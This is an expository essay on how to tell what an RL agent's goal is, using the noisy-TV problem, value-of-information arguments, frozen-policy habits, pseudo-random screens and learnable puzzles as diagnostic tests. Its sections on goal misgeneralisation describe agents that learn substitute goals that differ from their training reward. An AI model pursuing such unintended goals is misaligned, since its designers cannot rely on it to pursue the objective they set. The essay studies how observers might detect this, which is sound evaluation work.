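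The inequality also suggests a remedy. If both doors give the same reward, R⁺ − R⁻ is zero and no report is worth buying. The equivalent for the television is noise that cannot inform any choice. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a way to check for this with a diagram. The observer draws an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects, then adds an arrow from the television to the agent's decision. The television can be useful only if, given the agent's other observations, it still carries information about a reward that the decision can influence. The paper proves this for a single decision and for quantities that the decision does not affect, so the result applies better to a television that is already running than to one the agent operates with a remote control. In a fitness-tracker example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019),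 the step count is useful to the decision-maker and the estimated walking distance is not.

If the observer cannot remove the stakes, very weak information can serve the same purpose. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) points out that if an agent has finitely many useful actions, information that barely changes its belief is usually worthless, because the best action stays the same. Suppose the agent in Tiger is already 90% sure of the safe door and can listen only once. A contrary report would lower its confidence to 61%, and it would still open the same door. An agent that wants points should refuse to give up any for this report, but an agent that wants information would gain 0.10 nats from it.

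### Is wanting to be sure just wanting to guess right?

If usefulness explains so much, perhaps no agent needs a goal about its own beliefs, and there is a formal argument for this. In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) analyse the POMDP with information rewards, or POMDP-IR. At each step, the agent takes a normal action and also predicts the hidden state. The prediction has no effect on the world, but the agent earns a reward if it is correct. The reward depends only on the state and the agent's action, as in an ordinary POMDP.

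If the householder who is 90% confident that the house is safe gets 1 point for a correct guess, guessing "safe" has an expected reward of 0.9. Looking at the alarm panel first, then guessing "safe" if it is green and "not safe" if it is red, raises the expected reward to 0.935. So a householder who is rewarded only for guessing correctly will look at the panel, just as someone who wants to be sure would.

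The same method works for any reward on beliefs that is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph is the upper edge of a set of straight lines:

ρ(b) = max over i of Σ b(s) αᵢ(s)

Each line i becomes one prediction, which gives a reward of αᵢ(s) if the true state is s. Satsangi and colleagues prove that for any policy in the original problem, a matching policy in the new one has the same value at every belief. They also prove the reverse when the agent always makes the prediction with the highest expected reward.

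Negative entropy is a smooth curve, so the translation has to approximate it with tangent lines. For two states, Satsangi and colleagues use the tangents at the points where the probability of the first state is 0.3 and 0.7. The agent then loses about 0.36 points for a correct prediction and 1.20 for a wrong one. These losses are the negative natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent is in effect stating 70% confidence in its prediction and being penalized based on the probability it gave to the truth. More lines give it more levels of confidence to choose from, and matching the curve exactly would take infinitely many.

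Economists have a similar result. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. Every valid measure of uncertainty therefore also measures how badly somebody's decisions would turn out, and one could conclude from this that the distinction between belief-directed goals and world-state goals is empty.

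But the translation doesn't cover every belief-directed goal. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* lists several exceptions, such as keeping an adversary uninformed, or locating a museum visitor with at least a fixed level of certainty. Wei proves that a reward for expected information gain is concave in the belief, whereas a reward for being certain is convex. For example, looking at a coin under somebody's hand gives an agent 1 bit if it thinks heads and tails equally likely, and nothing if it already knows the answer. No set of predictions can reward the agent more for being unsure than for being certain, because the best prediction does at least as well on average when the agent knows more.

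This exception matters because surprise and information about the current frame, two of the goals expected to cause fixation, both give the most reward when the agent is unsure. The problem can be partly avoided when the hidden state never changes. The gains then add up to the agent's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty, so one scored prediction at the end can replace them if the agent does not discount future rewards.

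For goals that the translation does cover, an observer can check whether the agent has any prediction actions, such as submitting an answer or placing a bet. If it has none, the predictions exist only in the mathematics. In surveillance, Satsangi and colleagues point out, a human operator outside the model makes the decisions. In *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020), a "virtual" decision-maker computes the reward for a team's knowledge, and the reward does not depend on any action by the individual agents.

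An agent's preferences among sources of information can show which decisions it acts as if it has to make. Suppose a householder will call the police if the probability of a break-in is above 10%. A report that could only move the probability from 50% to 20% or 80% is useless to them, because they will call either way. A report that could move it from 15% to 5% is useful, because it could stop them from calling. Someone paid to guess correctly whether there was a break-in would change their guess at 50% instead, and someone who wants low entropy would value both reports.

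Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves that finitely many such comparisons are enough to identify an agent's useful actions, apart from their names, and the beliefs at which each is best, even if the observer doesn't know the agent's initial belief. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, maximises expected utility and has finitely many useful actions. Rankings alone cannot show how much the agent cares. Finding that out requires a few measurements of how much better one source is than another.

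The observer can compare the result with the actions available to the agent, then take those actions away. If the householder loses interest in the alarm panel once the phone is dead and the doors are bolted for the night, they wanted the information to decide whether to call. Continued interest would favour a goal about certainty. The check is harder for a system trained to answer questions, since it gets a reward for correct predictions. A goal about certainty and a goal of answering correctly may fit its behaviour equally well until the observer removes the questions.

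### Habits that look like goals

A network can keep approaching televisions after it has stopped computing any reward for surprise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), the part of the agent that measures prediction error is separate from the policy and is needed only to train it. If the designer freezes the policy and deploys it alone, the system no longer has to calculate prediction error. The policy may have learned a rule as simple as "approach screens".

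A frozen network's weights no longer change, so its output depends only on its input. If its only input is the current image, it will respond to a given frame in the same way whether that frame came from a random television or from a loop it has watched a thousand times, because it has no record of the earlier viewings. A frozen agent can respond to changes in its own uncertainty only through an input that carries its history, such as a recurrent network's memory or a language model's context window.

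An agent with such an input can respond in sophisticated ways. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that recurrent networks trained across many related tasks behaved almost exactly like agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Rentschler and Roberts tested how much memory their slot-machine agent needed. It scored 0.70 with a context of 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads its history), 0.55 with 64, and no better than random play with 32. In a small maze, which takes more steps per round, the score had already fallen from 0.67 to 0.12 at 256 tokens.

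An observer can test for a habit by showing a frozen agent a random television and a looping one for long enough for it to learn the loop, then clearing its memory and repeating the test. If the agent loses interest only in the loop, and regains it when its memory is cleared, it is responding to something it has learned since the freeze. If it treats both screens alike throughout, it may have a habit of approaching screens or a liking for moving pictures. It may also have too little memory to learn the loop, so the observer should first check that it has enough.

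Habits can also outlast a reward during training. *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) explains that when novelty wears off in an area, the policy has to "unlearn" its attraction to that area, which slows exploration. Its remedy is to train two policies side by side and regularly reset the one that has collected less intrinsic reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) attributes the problem to the agent learning to value a thing it has already observed rather than novelty itself. An observer with access to the training process could train a new policy on the current reward. If the new policy ignores a learned loop and the old one still visits it, the visits are left over from an earlier stage.

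*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives more direct evidence that agents learn goals that differ from their training rewards. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents tended to go for objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents retrained on a second object still valued features of the first, even if those features had no part in the new task. An observer therefore needs to know an agent's whole training history, not just its latest reward.

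*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how an agent can learn such a substitute goal. If training rarely includes situations where the substitute and the intended goal favour different actions, an agent that follows the substitute gets nearly the full reward. "Approach screens" could replace "seek surprise" if every screen in training was unpredictable and nothing else was. A designer can reduce the risk by adding predictable screens, and noise without screens, to training. Nobody appears to have tested this substitution with a noisy television, and the goals in Brown and Young's mazes were visible objects, not surprise.

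### Agents that are stuck or acting at random

An agent may also remain near a television because it cannot get away. Static may look so unlike the agent's training images that the policy repeats one useless action. The agent would then leave when the screen is off and stay when it is on, as if the noise attracted it. To rule this out, the observer should start some runs outside the room and check whether the agent walks in, leaves and comes back, which a stuck agent could not do.

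Random movement can produce long stays too. If an agent picks at random among eight moves and only one leads out of the room, it will stay for eight steps on average, and about one stay in four will last more than ten steps.

Brown and Young separated failure from preference by recording how often an agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. A test with a television should do the same. If an agent reaches the television in 30% of runs, the loop in 10%, and neither in the other 60%, reporting only that it preferred the television three to one would hide how often it failed.

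They also tested whether the agents' choices were coherent. They gave each object a score and assumed that choices follow the softmax rule. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the rest. In a television test, suppose an agent chooses the television over the loop 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and the loop over a blank wall 70% of the time (2.3 to 1). Under the softmax rule these odds multiply, so the agent should choose the television over the wall about 90% of the time (9.3 to 1). A result near 50% would suggest that no single scale of preference explains its choices.

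Coherence alone doesn't rule out randomness, because the choices of an agent that always chooses at random fit the rule perfectly if all the objects have equal scores. The scores also have to differ, and the differences have to remain when the observer swaps the objects' positions.

Random behaviour can also be temporary. Rentschler and Roberts trained one version of their slot-machine agent to maximise only the current round's reward. Its choices were nearly random at first and became more consistent as its record of past rounds grew. An observer who saw only the early rounds might think the agent was exploring on purpose.

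### Lawful sources that look like noise

As the repeating channels 1, 2, 1, 3 showed, a lawful sequence can act as noise for a weak model. Suppose a television keeps a hidden number x from 0 to 15. At each step it multiplies x by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. It shows frame 1 if the result is from 0 to 3, frame 2 if it is from 4 to 7, and so on. Starting from x = 1, the frames are

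1, 3, 3, 3, 2, 4, 4, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 4, 2, 2, 2

and then the sequence repeats. How surprising it is depends on what the agent's model can use.

| What the model uses to predict the next frame | Average surprise after learning |
|---|---|
| How often each frame appears | 2 bits |
| The current frame | 1.5 bits |
| The last three frames | 0 bits |

All three models could belong to agents rewarded for surprise, but only the first two agents would have a reason to stay. An observer who knows the rule, and so sees nothing unpredictable happening, might wrongly conclude that these two like changing pictures and aren't seeking surprise. The agent with the strongest model would leave once it had learned the sequence, and an observer who thought the frames were random would wrongly conclude that it doesn't seek surprise.

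Strong models can learn much longer sequences. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on generators that multiply, add and take a remainder as this television does. The networks learned to predict sequences with multipliers and added numbers they had not seen, for divisors up to 2³², or about 4 billion. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) used generators that also scramble each number before showing it. After 512 numbers from a new sequence, one network predicted the next with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would be right once in 256 tries. It did this from the numbers in its context, without any change to its weights, so an agent with frozen weights could also learn to predict such a television. The observer would have to wait several hundred frames to see the agent's behaviour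 change.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines randomness relative to an observer's computing time. The definition uses the program that, among those that run within a time limit T, gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the program itself. The part of the data that this program cannot predict is the time-bounded entropy. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find. Uniform noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple alternating pattern has little of either. Time-bounded entropy therefore measures how noisy a television is for a particular agent.

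Testing the agent's predictions on the actual sequence would prevent both errors. If the agent has no predictor that the observer can inspect, the observer can reward it for naming the next frame to see whether it can learn the sequence. The observer must remove this reward before the test, because it makes the frames useful to the agent. For the random television, a physical source of randomness is safer than a short program.

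### When an agent with the goal leaves

A curious agent of the kind Hou and colleagues designed should leave a noisy television, but so should an agent with no curiosity. The noisy-TV test alone therefore can't distinguish between them.

A strong task reward can also hide a weak interest in surprise. Suppose an agent values surprise at half a point per bit, so a look at the four-frame television is worth 1 point. If the alternative is an empty corridor worth nothing, then under the softmax rule with β = 1 the agent will choose the television 73% of the time, against 50% for an indifferent agent. If the alternative is a task worth 5 points, the figures drop to 1.8% and 0.7%. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favour of surprise-seeking would take an average of about 42 choices with the corridor and about 700 with the task. The observer should therefore run the test when the agent has finished its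 task or cannot work on it.

The test's result can also depend on how a language-model agent is run. Engländer found that the available tools, the amount of reasoning allowed and the wording of the prompt all changed how often agents acted on unexpected information. Even with the best combination, agents did not use everything they found, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made them use less. Before attributing an agent's indifference to a television to its goals, an observer should vary these settings and check that the agent reacts to a surprising event when reacting is clearly useful.

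### A learnable puzzle as a second test

A second screen with a pattern that the agent can learn would catch many of these false negatives. The rule in the earlier example could supply the pattern. The observer chooses the multiplier from 1, 5, 9 and 13, the added number from the eight odd numbers below 16, and the starting value from 0 to 15. This gives 512 possible settings, so an agent that knows the type of rule but not the setting has at most 9 bits to learn. The first frame provides 2 bits, compared with 0.44 bits about the frequencies from the first frame of a random television.

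The table gives the predictions for an agent that already knows the television's frequencies, can learn the puzzle and has something else to do.

| Goal | Random television | Puzzle before it is learned | Puzzle after it is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| Information about the current frame | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| Information about fixed rules | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |
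| Seeing images change | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| A state of the world unrelated to either screen | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |

If an agent passes by the television but works on the puzzle until it has learned it, the agent is probably seeking information about rules. Once the agent has lost interest, the observer can change the setting and keep the same four frames. Novelty would be hard to use as an explanation for renewed interest, since the pictures are all familiar. For language models, the fixed recipes in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game could serve as the puzzle.

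The puzzle's difficulty has to suit the agent. If the puzzle is too easy, the agent will finish it before the observer can measure any interest. If it is too hard for the agent to learn, it is effectively another noisy television. Using puzzles at several levels of difficulty would help, with a separate check of which ones the agent can learn.

Usefulness is a confound here too. Rentschler and Roberts's agent learned to explore because regularities in its world repeatedly led to reward, and an agent with that history might study any new pattern. The observer can give the agent long experience of puzzles that never affect its reward, and make sure its memory is long enough to hold that experience. If the agent gradually loses interest in new puzzles that it could still learn, it was probably studying puzzles because they might lead to reward.
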